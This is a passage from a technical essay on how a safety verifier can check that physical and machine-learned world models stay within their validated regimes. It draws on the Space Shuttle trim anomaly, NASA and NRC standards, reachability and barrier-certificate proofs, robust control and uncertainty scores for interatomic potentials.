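Quantum chemistry has a similar check. Coupled-cluster methods, which are among the most accurate ways to calculate a molecule's energy, usually start from one arrangement of the electrons and add corrections. The T1 diagnostic measures the size of the corrections that move a single electron. Chemists commonly treat a value above about 0.02 as a sign that the starting arrangement was poor and that the energy may be unreliable. This rule of thumb sometimes flags accurate results and misses inaccurate ones.

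F = kx has no such check. It calculates only the stretch, so its answer for a 30 kg load looks as plausible as its answer for 5 kg. A checker can detect the mistake only by using a limit from outside the model.

Such a limit works best if the model's errors push the calculated value towards it. For example, at Mach 24 and an altitude of about 73 km, the perfect-gas model predicts a temperature of roughly 23,000 kelvin just behind the shock at a vehicle's nose. The true temperature is much lower, because breaking up air molecules absorbs energy, but the overestimate still exceeds the 600-kelvin limit, so the verifier receives a warning. With the magnet under the iron load, the error goes the other way, and the calculated stretch stays within the limit.

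### The first Space Shuttle flight

The Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981, on mission STS-1. During the fastest part of re-entry, its nose pitched up more than engineers had predicted. To keep the Orbiter balanced, the body flap, a hinged surface under the engines, had to deflect about 16 degrees, twice as far as they had expected. The flap could move that far, and the Orbiter landed safely.

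The preflight predictions came from many hours of wind-tunnel tests. No tunnel could reproduce every condition of re-entry at once, so engineers had to decide which conditions mattered most and scale the results accordingly. Over the following years, they blamed the discrepancy variously on high speed, friction in the thin air and chemistry in the hot air.

Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995) separated these explanations in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, using tests in five wind tunnels and computer simulations. They found that the important quantity was γ, the ratio of specific heats, which affects how a gas's pressure changes as it expands. Cool air has a γ of 1.4. Behind the Orbiter's shock, the air became so hot that its molecules broke up, and in the simulations γ fell to about 1.14 near the body. The lower γ reduced the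 pressure under the rear of the Orbiter, so the tail sank and the nose rose.

The table compares the tunnels with the flight. The pitching moment is a dimensionless measure of the tendency to turn nose-up.

| Test | Mach number | γ near the vehicle | Pitching moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air tunnels | 6 and 10 | 1.4 | Roughly as predicted before the flight |
| Helium tunnel | 20 | 1.67 | Too far nose-down compared with the flight |
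| Tunnel using the heavy gas CF₄ | 6 | About 1.15 | 0.027 to 0.029 more nose-up than in air |
| STS-1 | About 24 | About 1.14 | About 0.03 more nose-up than predicted |

The helium tunnel nearly matched the flight's Mach number and its Reynolds number, which compares a flow's momentum with its friction, but its γ was wrong in the opposite direction, and so was its result. The CF₄ tunnel ran at a quarter of the flight's Mach number but had nearly the right γ, and it reproduced the anomaly. This is strong evidence that hot-gas chemistry was the main cause. The simulations agreed, although with the flap undeflected they gave a larger change than the tunnel did, 0.040 instead of 0.029. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) reached the same conclusion, and its calculations predicted the flap's deflection to within 10 per cent.

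Checking the Knudsen number would not have caught the error. At 73 km the mean free path is about 1.5 millimetres and the Orbiter was 33 metres long, so the ratio of these lengths, the Knudsen number, was around 0.00005, deep in the continuum regime. The condition on temperature, however, would have failed by a huge margin. A model needs a separate condition for each of its assumptions, because satisfying one does not show that the others hold.

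The engineers had considered hot-gas effects before the flight. Brauckmann and colleagues report that the data were too uncertain, so the engineers widened the allowed error in the predictions but left the predictions unchanged. A verifier could also widen the tolerance, provided it proved the plan safe for every value within it. It would need some evidence that the tolerance was wide enough. Outside the tested conditions, that evidence would have to come from a better model or a test like the one in CF₄.

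### How NASA and the nuclear regulator record limits

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) requires a written record much like the table at the start of this section. NASA developed the standard after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. During Columbia's last flight, engineers had used an impact model called Crater far outside its validated range. The record must include the model's assumptions and their consequences, the uses NASA permits, and two kinds of limit. "M&S limits" are the widest bounds within which the model produces results at all. The domain of validation is the narrower region where its results have agreed well enough with experiments or another accepted reference. For example, a program for springs might accept any stretch up to a metre, even though its maker tested it only up to 10 cm.

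Before using the model, engineers compare the proposed use with the permitted ones. If the use falls outside the domain of validation, they may still go ahead, but they must attach a warning to the results that specifies the type of limit exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences. For the 30 kg load, engineers might write that the stretch exceeds the tested range by 19.4 cm, that the metal may yield, and that the load may hit the table. When they report results to the decision-maker, they must also warn of any violated assumptions and estimate the impact, at least in words. If they cannot describe the uncertainty, they must say so.

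The standard also grades the evidence for a model from 0 to 4. The top grade for validation requires favourable comparisons for every output across the system's whole operating range. NASA lets each project set its own minimum grade. Judging each output separately is sensible because accuracy can differ between outputs. At Mach 6 and 10, the Shuttle's preflight predictions matched the force pushing on the Orbiter's underside much better than they matched the pitching moment.

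The standard defines the domain of validation as a region that encloses the successful tests, but such a region can contain gaps. If a laboratory tests a steel part at 20 and 600 degrees Celsius, the region includes 300 degrees, even though some steels become less ductile around that temperature. So the record should list the test points as well as the outer limits.

NASA (2026) added guidance on AI models when it revised the companion handbook in February. In the handbook, NASA recommends building checks into the software, such as one that detects when an input is outside the range of a lookup table. NASA also warns that the perfect-gas assumption, which suits flow below or slightly above the speed of sound, may fail when a vehicle enters a planet's atmosphere. When a project must use a model outside its domain of validation, NASA advises running further tests at every opportunity to extend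 that domain. If operational data later confirm a prediction, engineers can extend the domain to include it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for more work before anyone relies on the computer codes that companies use to simulate reactor accidents. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2005), a company first chooses the outputs that determine safety, such as the highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. Experts then list the physical phenomena that could affect those outputs in each part of the reactor and each phase of the accident, and rank them by importance in a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). Many such tables also rate how well people understand each phenomenon.

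The ranking determines which experiments the company needs. Companies can't melt full-size reactors to test a code, so most of the data come from smaller rigs, and the company has to show that the important phenomena behave the same way at full scale. If the evidence is inadequate, it has to improve the model, find more data or make assumptions that err on the side of safety. The NRC can limit how a code may be used when it approves it, and a company that wants to go beyond those limits needs a new justification.

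A verifier could use a ranking table to decide which validity conditions to check most carefully. For the Orbiter, hot-gas chemistry would have ranked high in importance and low in understanding, a combination that calls for an experiment. But the experts can only rank phenomena they have thought of, and a planner may propose a mechanism that none of them considered.

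## Proving that every step of a plan stays inside those conditions

A plan can satisfy a validity condition at its start and end but break it in between. For example, a 9 kg load hanging still stretches the spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre by 8.8 cm, which is within its tested limit of 10 cm. But if someone hooks the load on and lets go instead of lowering it slowly, the load picks up speed as it falls, and F = kx predicts a stretch of 17.6 cm before it bounces back. In the model, friction eventually brings the load to rest at 8.8 cm, so a verifier that checked only the end state would approve the drop.

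The proof must show that each validity condition holds for every starting state the plan allows and every disturbance the world model includes, at every moment until the plan ends and at every point of every object involved.

### Following every possible path

The reachable set contains every state that the plan could bring about. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) defines it first for a single moment and then for a time interval, by combining the sets for all the moments in the interval. The set for the interval includes the lowest point of the bouncing load.

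Exact reachable sets are usually too hard to compute, so programs compute an over-approximation, a larger set with a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. If the larger set lies inside the regime, the exact set does too, provided the equations are right. For example, a dropped load of between 4 and 5 kg stretches the spring by at most 9.8 cm. A computed range of 0 to 9.9 cm proves that the plan meets the condition, but a cruder program might compute 0 to 11 cm, which doesn't prove it, and the verifier would then reject a plan that was fine.

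Such false alarms are more common in long plans. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) describes the wrapping effect, in which each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set, so the excess grows. If each step makes the set 2 per cent too wide, the set is about seven times too wide after a hundred steps.

The software can also be wrong. Hellwig and colleagues point out that reachability tools round their numbers, and that nobody has formally verified a tool that uses zonotopes, box-like shapes with parallel opposite faces that are popular because they are fast to compute with. They compute an answer with a fast tool, then check it with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for physical systems. Their proof covers the time between a controller's measurements as well as the measurement times themselves.

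### Barrier certificates

A verifier can also avoid computing the reachable set, by finding a boundary that the system cannot cross. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that describes such a boundary. As defined in *Control Closure Certificates* (2025), it has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or less in every starting state.
2. B is above zero in every unsafe state.
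3. Whenever B is zero or less, the controller has an action that keeps it so at the next step.

The dropped load needs no controller, because its energy works as a barrier. If m is the load's mass, v its speed, x the stretch and g the strength of gravity, let

B = ½mv² + ½kx² − mgx

B is zero when someone lets go of the load, and friction can only reduce it. For a load under about 5.1 kg, B is positive at any stretch beyond 10 cm, because stretching the spring that far takes more energy than gravity supplies. Since B can't rise above zero, a dropped load of 5 kg never stretches the spring past 10 cm. The 5.1 kg limit is half the limit for a load lowered slowly, and the verifier can prove it without calculating where the load is at any particular time.

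*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is easier to prove that a system stays inside a safe set by checking individual states instead of every possible path. By Nagumo's theorem, it is enough to check that at each point on the edge of the set, the controller can make the system move along the edge or inwards.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is an alternative to barrier functions. It calculates how far the best possible controller could keep the system from failure from each starting state. This method comes closest to finding the largest safe set, but the classical version suits only systems with few variables. Barrier functions can need very little computation when the equations have a suitable structure, although limits on the strength of the controls make them harder to design.

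One of their test cases is a small car that has to stay on a track, with a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and a limited turning rate. The equations don't model tyre slip, so the limits on speed and turning could also serve as validity conditions. In both methods, a verifier can treat untested states the same way as unsafe ones, as states the system must not reach.

### Checking every point of an object

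A condition can fail at one place even when the average value satisfies it. Suppose a wide steel plate is under a tension of 100 megapascals (MPa), and its steel yields at 250 MPa. The average stress is well within the regime of the elastic model, which assumes that metal springs back fully. But if the plate has a small round hole, the force has to pass around it, and the stress reaches about 300 MPa at two points on the hole's edge, so the metal yields there.

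The overstressed area is tiny. Along a line through the centre of the hole, at right angles to the tension, the elastic model gives a stress in MPa of

100 × (1 + a²/2r² + 3a⁴/2r⁴)

where a is the hole's radius and r the distance from its centre. One radius away from the edge, the stress has already fallen to 122 MPa. It exceeds 250 MPa only within about 9 per cent of a radius from the edge, which for a hole 1 cm across is less than half a millimetre. A simulation that calculates stresses at points a few millimetres apart could miss it.

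The verifier needs an upper bound on the stress everywhere in the plate. Around every small round hole, for instance, it can multiply the nominal stress by three. A little yielding near a hole may do no harm under a steady load, but cracks can start there if the plan loads and unloads the plate thousands of times.

### Using a model to prove that it still applies

These proofs use the model to show that the system never leaves the model's regime. The reasoning isn't circular, because the model is accurate until the moment of any exit. In the energy argument for the spring, every state with B at or below zero has a stretch under 10 cm, so the proof uses F = kx only where the maker has tested it.

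Reachability programs solve a similar problem by guessing. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes a method that replaces complicated equations with simpler linear ones at each time step. The program guesses a set that the system will stay in, bounds the error of the linear equations over that set, and computes the reachable set including this error. If the reachable set lies inside the guess, the guess was right. Otherwise the program repeats the process. *Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) also accounts for this kind of error by computing a reachable set for the linear equations and adding a second set for what they leave out.

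A verifier could treat the physical error of a working model the same way if it also required the guessed set to lie inside the regime. But only experiments or a better theory can bound the error of the full equations, whereas a program can calculate the error of a linear approximation from those equations.

Suppose experiments have provided such a bound. Inside the regime, the real system's rate of change differs from the modelled one by at most d. The model also has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that if two states are a distance e apart, the model's rates of change at those states differ by at most L × e. If the real and modelled paths start together, the distance between them grows at a rate of at most d + Le. After a time t, it is therefore at most

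(d/L) × (exp(Lt) − 1)

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses it to bound how far an estimate of a system's state can drift between checks, adding the term e₀ × exp(Lt) for an initial error of e₀.

The bound holds only while the real path is inside the regime, so the verifier must also show that the real path never leaves. It can do this by checking that the modelled path always stays further from the edge of the regime than the bound. If the real path did leave, there would be a first moment when it reached the edge, because it cannot jump. It would have been inside until then, so the bound would apply, and at that moment the two paths would be no further apart than the bound allows. But the modelled path is always further than that from the edge, so the real path cannot reach it.

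### How long the bound stays useful

For a vehicle whose model has d = 0.01 metres per second and L = 0.5 per second, the bound over a 4-second plan is 0.02 × (exp(2) − 1), or about 0.13 metres. If the modelled path stays more than 0.13 metres from the edge, the real vehicle stays inside. The required distance grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so it soon becomes too large to be practical.

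| Length of plan | Required distance from the edge |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.3 cm |
| 4 seconds | 13 cm |
| 10 seconds | 2.9 metres |
| 20 seconds | 440 metres |
| 30 seconds | 65 km |

With a margin of one metre, the verifier can approve plans up to 7.9 seconds long. Making the model ten times more accurate raises this limit to only 12.4 seconds.

For many systems the bound is far too pessimistic, because L measures the fastest possible separation without regard to its direction. For a 5 kg load on the spring, L is about 14 per second when stretch and speed are put on matching scales, so exp(Lt) passes 10²⁴ within four seconds. But the load just bobs up and down, and two paths that start close together in the model stay close. The real path drifts from the modelled one by at most d × t.

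Feedback can make the required margin independent of the plan's length. Suppose a controller measures the vehicle's distance h from a line and, according to the model, never lets h shrink faster than α × h per second. The vehicle then has to approach the line more and more slowly. If the real speed towards the line can exceed the modelled speed by up to γ, the vehicle can cross the line by at most γ/α. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) states this result in a more general form. With γ = 0.01 metres per second and α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 2 cm, however long the plan lasts. The verifier can therefore draw the line 2 cm inside the regime, but it then has to check that the controller can obey the rule at the new line.

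In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) use a margin that changes with the state. They design a barrier for a simple model of a drone, a point that can accelerate in any direction, and transfer it to a detailed model in which the drone has to tilt to move sideways. The safe set shrinks more where the two models differ more. Both are mathematical models, so a checker still needs evidence that the detailed one matches a real drone.

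In chaotic systems, such as the weather or a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it, nearby paths separate exponentially. A one-millimetre error that doubles every second grows to about a metre in ten seconds. No verifier can predict such a path for long, but it may not need to. The double pendulum's energy limits how fast its arms can swing, so there can still be a proof for a plan that depends only on that speed limit, though probably not for one that needs an arm to be in a particular place after a minute.

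### Error bands instead of a hard edge

With a hard limit of 10 cm, the verifier trusts the model at a stretch of 9.9 cm and treats 10.1 cm as unknown, although a model's accuracy usually declines gradually. The verifier could instead use an error band that widens towards the edge of the regime. Tests on the spring might show that F = kx is accurate to 0.5 per cent at 5 cm, 2 per cent at 8 cm and 5 per cent at 10 cm. The verifier would then use the error for each stretch in the plan, so a plan that stayed near the middle of the regime would get tighter predictions.

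A band can also allow plans that a single threshold would forbid. Fermi's theory of the weak force is accurate to 1 per cent up to 8 GeV, but a plan that can tolerate an error of 7 per cent could use it up to 20 GeV. At higher energies the band becomes so wide that the safety proof fails, so the checker doesn't need a separate condition to rule the plan out. Without a formula for the spring's error beyond 10 cm, its band must be infinitely wide there, which amounts to a hard limit.

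In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) argue that a model used to design a controller should give a set of possible outputs for each input. The set should include at least every output that experimenters have observed, and ideally every output the real system could ever produce. They say it is impossible to ensure the latter, so the engineer always has to take a "leap of faith". They add that a good controller keeps a system in the range where simple linear equations work. A plan's controller can therefore help keep its own model valid.

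### Plans that need fast control

Robust control, a branch of engineering, uses error bands to design controllers. The bands often depend on frequency, meaning how quickly the controller's commands alternate. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that models tend to be accurate for slow changes and less accurate for fast ones. Engineers may not have thought the fast effects worth measuring, or may have left them out to keep the equations simple.

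Consider a robot arm whose model treats it as rigid. A real arm bends, which hardly matters in slow movements but causes vibration in fast ones. At each frequency, the uncertainty weight W is the model's largest possible relative error, and the closed-loop response T is the fraction of a commanded movement that the arm follows. The arm is certain to be stable if it is stable in the model and

|W × T| < 1 at every frequency

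To see why, let P be the modelled response of the arm to its motor and C the response of the controller to an error in position. A signal that goes once around the loop, from the arm through the sensor and the controller back to the arm, is multiplied by PC. If PC equals −1 at some frequency, each correction arrives at the wrong time and at full strength, so a vibration at that frequency never dies away. The real value of PC can lie anywhere in a circle of radius |W × PC| around the modelled value. LibreTexts' *Design for Robustness* shows that this circle must not reach −1, so |W × PC| must be smaller than |1 + PC|, the distance from the modelled value to −1. Since T is PC/(1 + PC), dividing both sides by |1 + PC| gives the condition.

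Suppose the model's error is 10 per cent at 2 radians per second (about one swing every three seconds) and grows in proportion to frequency over the range that matters. One plan needs the arm to respond within about 0.2 seconds, and another within 0.025 seconds. The table uses a standard simple form for T for both plans.

| Frequency (radians per second) | Model error W | W × T, slow plan | W × T, fast plan |
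|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| 80 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.79 |

The slow plan passes easily, because the arm barely responds at frequencies where the model is poor. The fast plan fails from about 23 radians per second upwards. Even if it keeps the arm's position, speed and temperature within their tested limits throughout, it still relies on the model where the model is unreliable. The record for the arm therefore needs a condition on the speed of control. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* requires T to stay below 1/W. For example, where the model could be wrong by 200 per cent, the arm must follow less than half of a command.

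A plan can fail the test even if the real arm would not vibrate out of control. Dahleh and colleagues prove that when the test fails, some system within the error band would be unstable, but the real arm may not behave like that system. The test ignores the timing of the model's error and any knowledge of which part of the arm causes it, so it can reject good plans. It can also approve a bad plan if the arm has an instability of its own that the model lacks, because the error band is valid only if the engineers have found every such instability.

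### The chance of an error at each step

Sometimes engineers cannot bound a model's error and can only estimate how often the model is wrong. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues covers that case. It is the minimum probability that all n steps are free of error when the chance of an error at each step is at most ε. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.905, so the plan could still have almost a one in ten chance of failing.

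This is far from the sample specification in Dalrymple's founding thesis, which requires a probability of harm below one in ten thousand. To meet it, a plan of a thousand steps would need an ε of about one in ten million. To support that figure by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 30 million trials without an error.

Strictly, ε must limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. This is not the main difficulty, because even if errors at different steps are related in an unknown way, the chance of at least one error is at most n × ε, so the plan is still safe with probability at least 0.9.

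Using the same ε for every step of the plan is much harder to justify. Suppose 999 steps are routine, with an error probability of one in a million each, and one step uses an untested temperature at which the model has an even chance of being wrong. The average error probability is about 0.0005. With that average, the formula gives a 0.61 probability that the model is right throughout, but the true probability is 0.50, because averaging obscures the one bad step.

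*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse mainly by using the central corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely visited. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered also use it. Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error often assume that the data will keep coming from the same places, which stops being true when the robot changes its behaviour. He wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. A planner that searches for the best-scoring plan is more likely to include them.

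So the verifier should first prove that every step meets the validity conditions, and only then apply an ε measured under those conditions.

### Variables the model does not contain

All these proofs cover only the variables in the world model. Mootz and colleagues construct a system with two variables whose model contains only the first. The model predicts the first variable perfectly, so d is zero and no margin seems necessary. The second variable has no effect on the first, but it grows on its own and eventually makes the system unsafe.

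Suppose a robot arm is holding a flask, and the model describes only the arm. A reaction in the flask is at 1 per cent of the dangerous rate and grows continuously at 50 per cent per second, so it becomes dangerous after about nine seconds. An arm holding a flask of water would go through exactly the same positions and receive the same commands. Mootz and colleagues prove that no monitor can distinguish two such cases if its only inputs are the modelled variables and the commands.

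Some hidden variables are less harmful. If the reaction dies down by itself, a fixed safety margin can cover its effect. If it shakes the arm, the verifier may be able to infer the reaction from the arm's movements. But when a hidden variable grows without limit, makes the system less and less safe, and has no detectable effect on the other variables, the only remedy is to add it to the model and measure it.

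## Detecting unfamiliar materials and conditions in fitted models

The maker of a spring can write its regime as x ≤ 10 cm because F = kx has a single input and the tests covered a range of it. Models fitted to large datasets rarely come with such a limit. One example is the interatomic potential, a function that materials scientists use to calculate the energy of a group of atoms from their positions and chemical elements. They fit it to many quantum-mechanical calculations, usually with density functional theory, and it then gives similar answers with a tiny fraction of the computation. The newest "universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table, and some have tens of millions of parameters. Because these potentials were not derived by dropping a small term from a better theory, they have no neglected term whose size would indicate where they fail.

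Models that predict a material's strength from its composition have the same problem, as do simulators that learn object motion from recordings. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that anyone who deploys a system trained in such a simulator should first establish that the simulator is valid for the intended use. It also raises the much harder question of where the simulator stops being reliable.

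A checker could record the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and flag any plan outside those ranges. This catches a plan hotter than anything in the data, but it misses unusual combinations. If the data contain only hot samples at low pressure and cold samples at high pressure, a plan that combines high temperature with high pressure can pass both range checks. Researchers therefore calculate novelty scores, which measure how far a proposed case lies from the data as a whole.

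### Distance from the data

The simplest novelty score is the distance from the proposed case to the nearest training case, with each case written as a list of numbers called features. Counting the training cases nearby is a little safer, because a single isolated training case then doesn't make everything near it look familiar.

Either score depends heavily on the choice of features. If the only features of a steel are its percentages of iron, carbon and other elements, a bar quenched in water is at distance zero from a slowly cooled bar of the same composition, though the quenched bar can be far harder and more brittle. For neural networks, researchers often use the values in the network's inner layers as features, where cases that the network handles similarly tend to lie close together.

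### The extrapolation grade

*Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials* (Podryabinkin and Shapeev, 2016) proposes a score with a more exact meaning, called the extrapolation grade. It applies to potentials whose energy is a sum of fixed functions of the atoms' positions, each multiplied by a fitted parameter. Any prediction of such a model is also a weighted sum of the energies of selected training cases, and the grade is the largest absolute value among these weights. If the grade is at most 1, the model is interpolating.

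A straight line fitted at x = 1 and x = 3 is the simplest example. If the measured values there are y₁ and y₃, the line's prediction at any x is

(3 − x)/2 × y₁ + (x − 1)/2 × y₃

The table gives the weights at a few points. The last two columns use y = x² as the true law, so y₁ = 1 and y₃ = 9.

| x | Weights on y₁ and y₃ | Grade | Largest growth of errors in y₁ and y₃ | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
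| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 times | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 times | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | −1 and 2 | 2 | 3 times | 17 | 25 |
| 10 | −3.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 | 8 times | 37 | 100 |

At x = 5, if y₁ is too low by 0.1 and y₃ too high by 0.1, the prediction is too high by 0.3, and the grade of 2 gives a reasonable warning of this. At x = 2 the grade is only 0.5, but the line is still wrong by 1 because the truth is a curve. If the truth had been a straight line, measured exactly, the prediction at x = 5 would have been perfect despite its grade. The grade depends only on where the data points lie, not on the values measured there. A program can therefore calculate it before running a slow quantum calculation, but can't use it to detect that the model has the wrong shape.

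For a model with m parameters, the method selects m training cases that are as varied as possible. It puts the values of the fixed functions for each case in a row of a matrix and looks for the rows that give the largest determinant. For the line, the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 3), and the determinant is 2. Replacing x = 3 with x = 5 would double the determinant to 4. The grade at x = 5 is this factor of two, so a grade above 1 means that swapping in the new case would make the selected data more varied.

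If the model has the right form and each selected value is off by at most δ, a prediction is off by at most m × grade × δ. With hundreds of parameters, this bound is far too loose to use in a proof, although the errors usually partly cancel. Researchers instead use the grade as a warning and set its thresholds by trial and error.

*The MLIP package* (Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues, 2020) describes software that applies two thresholds to the grade. Above about 2, the program saves the arrangement of atoms for a new quantum calculation, and above about 10 it stops the simulation. In a demonstration on aluminium at 900 kelvin, the first potential, trained on ten cases, completed only one time step before it needed more data. After 58 rounds and 225 added cases, the potential completed all 10,000 steps without an alarm, but its error on separate test cases fell only from 13.5 to 12 per cent.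 Novikov and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to coarse settings in the quantum calculations used for training, which the grade cannot detect.

*Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) calculates a grade for each atom separately. This suits a verifier, because one strange site in a large crystal would otherwise be easy to miss. For models that are not simple weighted sums, the method uses a weighted-sum approximation near the fitted parameters, so the link between weights and errors is only approximate.

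### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another common score is how much predictions differ within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models may start from different random values or train on different samples of the data. *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations* (2025) uses different samples and finds a threshold by experiment. When a case scores above the threshold, the method treats it as outside the training data and requests new quantum calculations.

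Suppose the data are the values of x² at 1, 2 and 3, and each member of the ensemble is a line through two of these points. At x = 5 the three lines predict 13, 17 and 19. The spread is a useful warning, but the true value is 25, well outside the range of predictions. With data only at 1 and 3, every member would be the same line, so the predictions would have no spread at any x.

Tests on real potentials are not very encouraging. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested an ensemble of four models on 3.76 million molecules that were not in the training data. They classed a prediction as unreliable if its error exceeded 1.64 kilocalories per mole, or about 0.07 eV per molecule. The rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was only 0.229, where 1 would mean that ranking the molecules by disagreement also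 ranked them by error. When they labelled the half with more disagreement as unreliable and the rest as reliable, 57.6 per cent of the labels were correct. Calling every prediction reliable would have scored 60 per cent. This comparison is slightly unfair to the ensemble, because only 40 per cent of the predictions were unreliable and labelling half as unreliable guarantees some mistakes, but a perfect ranking would still have scored 90 per cent.

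Their alternative is a small classifier, trained on known errors, that takes the potential's internal numbers as input. It was right for 71.6 per cent of the molecules. On the 24 per cent where it was at least 90 per cent confident in either direction, it was right 93.2 per cent of the time. The classifier is clearly better, but it learned from examples of failure, and there may be none for a new kind of material.

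Ensembles can also mislead most in unfamiliar cases. Mehdi and colleagues cite *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that disagreement between an ensemble's models can level off or even shrink outside the training data while their errors grow. This can happen because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

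Researchers have tried several ways to fix this. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) builds an ensemble that allows for the model having the wrong form. The range between the lowest and highest predictions of its 500 members contained all but 2.1 per cent of the reference energies and all but 3.3 per cent of the forces. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) combines potentials of different designs, which seems wise, though such potentials can still share training data. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) trains the error estimator itself on large, varied datasets. In tests on how strongly molecules stick to surfaces, the estimator was trained further on each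 new dataset, and its estimates then correlated positively with the actual errors on every dataset, including the hardest. A checker could therefore use this method only after someone had collected data on the new material.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's prediction and guarantees how often the interval contains the true value. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. To get 90 per cent intervals:

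1. Set aside 99 cases that the model was not trained on.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each of them and sort the errors.
3. Take the 90th smallest error, q.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus q.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 90 per cent. Mehdi and colleagues note that researchers have recently adapted the method to interatomic potentials, and that it works without changing the potential.

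The guarantee depends on the new case coming from the same source as the calibration cases, which is in doubt when a planner proposes an unfamiliar material. It is also an average, so a method with 90 per cent coverage overall can still fail on every compound of one element. To reach the one-in-ten-thousand level in Dalrymple's sample specification, a checker would need at least 9,999 calibration cases.

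### Universal potentials under pressure

Pressure is a good test of how fitted models behave outside their data, because most training sets consist largely of crystals at normal pressure. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure*, Loew, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ran 32 million quantum calculations on 190,000 compounds at up to 150 gigapascals (GPa), about 1.5 million atmospheres. They tested eight published potentials on a held-out 5 per cent of the compounds. The team used each potential to adjust crystals until the forces balanced, then compared the results with density functional theory. The table gives the average energy error in meV (thousandths of an eV) per atom for five of the eight, and for two versions that the team trained further on compressed crystals.

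| Potential | Normal pressure | 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 33.8 | 346.8 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 6.9 | 163.5 |
| ORB-v3 | 4.7 | 113.8 |
| MatterSim-v1 | 11.1 | 76.6 |
| eSEN-30M | 4.1 | 41.7 |
| MatterSim, trained further | 73.5 | 31.1 |
| eSEN, trained further | 24.6 | 32.4 |

All eight potentials became less accurate under pressure. Further training on compressed crystals reduced the errors at 150 GPa but increased them at normal pressure, so retraining can extend a model's regime of validity in one direction and shrink it in another. After any retraining, a verifier has to discard the old record of the model's limits.

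De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, repeated the test with newer calculation settings and five other potentials. The potentials' average errors ranged from 56 to 68 meV per atom at 25 GPa and from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom at 150 GPa. Of the four potentials trained on the same data, TensorNet was the most accurate at normal pressure and the least accurate at 150 GPa.

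Depending on the potential, between 5 and 57 per cent of results at 150 GPa were off by more than 1 eV per atom, over a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Few of these failures would have been obvious from the program's behaviour. With TensorNet, 88 per cent of the calculations finished normally, but more than half of the results had errors that large. In two of the five potentials, atoms repelled each other too weakly, and many crystals collapsed. MACE kept the crystals close to the right shape but sometimes gave them a badly wrong energy, so a check on the geometry would have missed the error.

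A conformal interval calibrated at normal pressure can fail badly at high pressure. MACE's average error at normal pressure was 37 meV per atom, so an interval of plus or minus 100 meV per atom would seem more than wide enough. At 150 GPa its median error was 202 meV per atom, so the same interval would miss the true value more than half the time.

De Breuck and colleagues then trained two versions of a new potential that differed only in their training data. Both had an average error of 13.6 meV at normal pressure. At 150 GPa, the error was 21 meV for the version whose data included compressed crystals and 69 meV for the other. Like Loew and colleagues, they blame gaps in the training data more than the design of the models. The design still matters, because potentials trained on the same data differed widely in how badly they failed.

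A written limit is enough to catch extreme pressure, but chemistry is harder to cover this way. Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, found that most universal potentials predict the volumes of transition metals very well but are noticeably weaker for the groups containing sodium and calcium. These are pure elements, which are far simpler than most materials a planner might propose.

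### GNoME and the A-Lab

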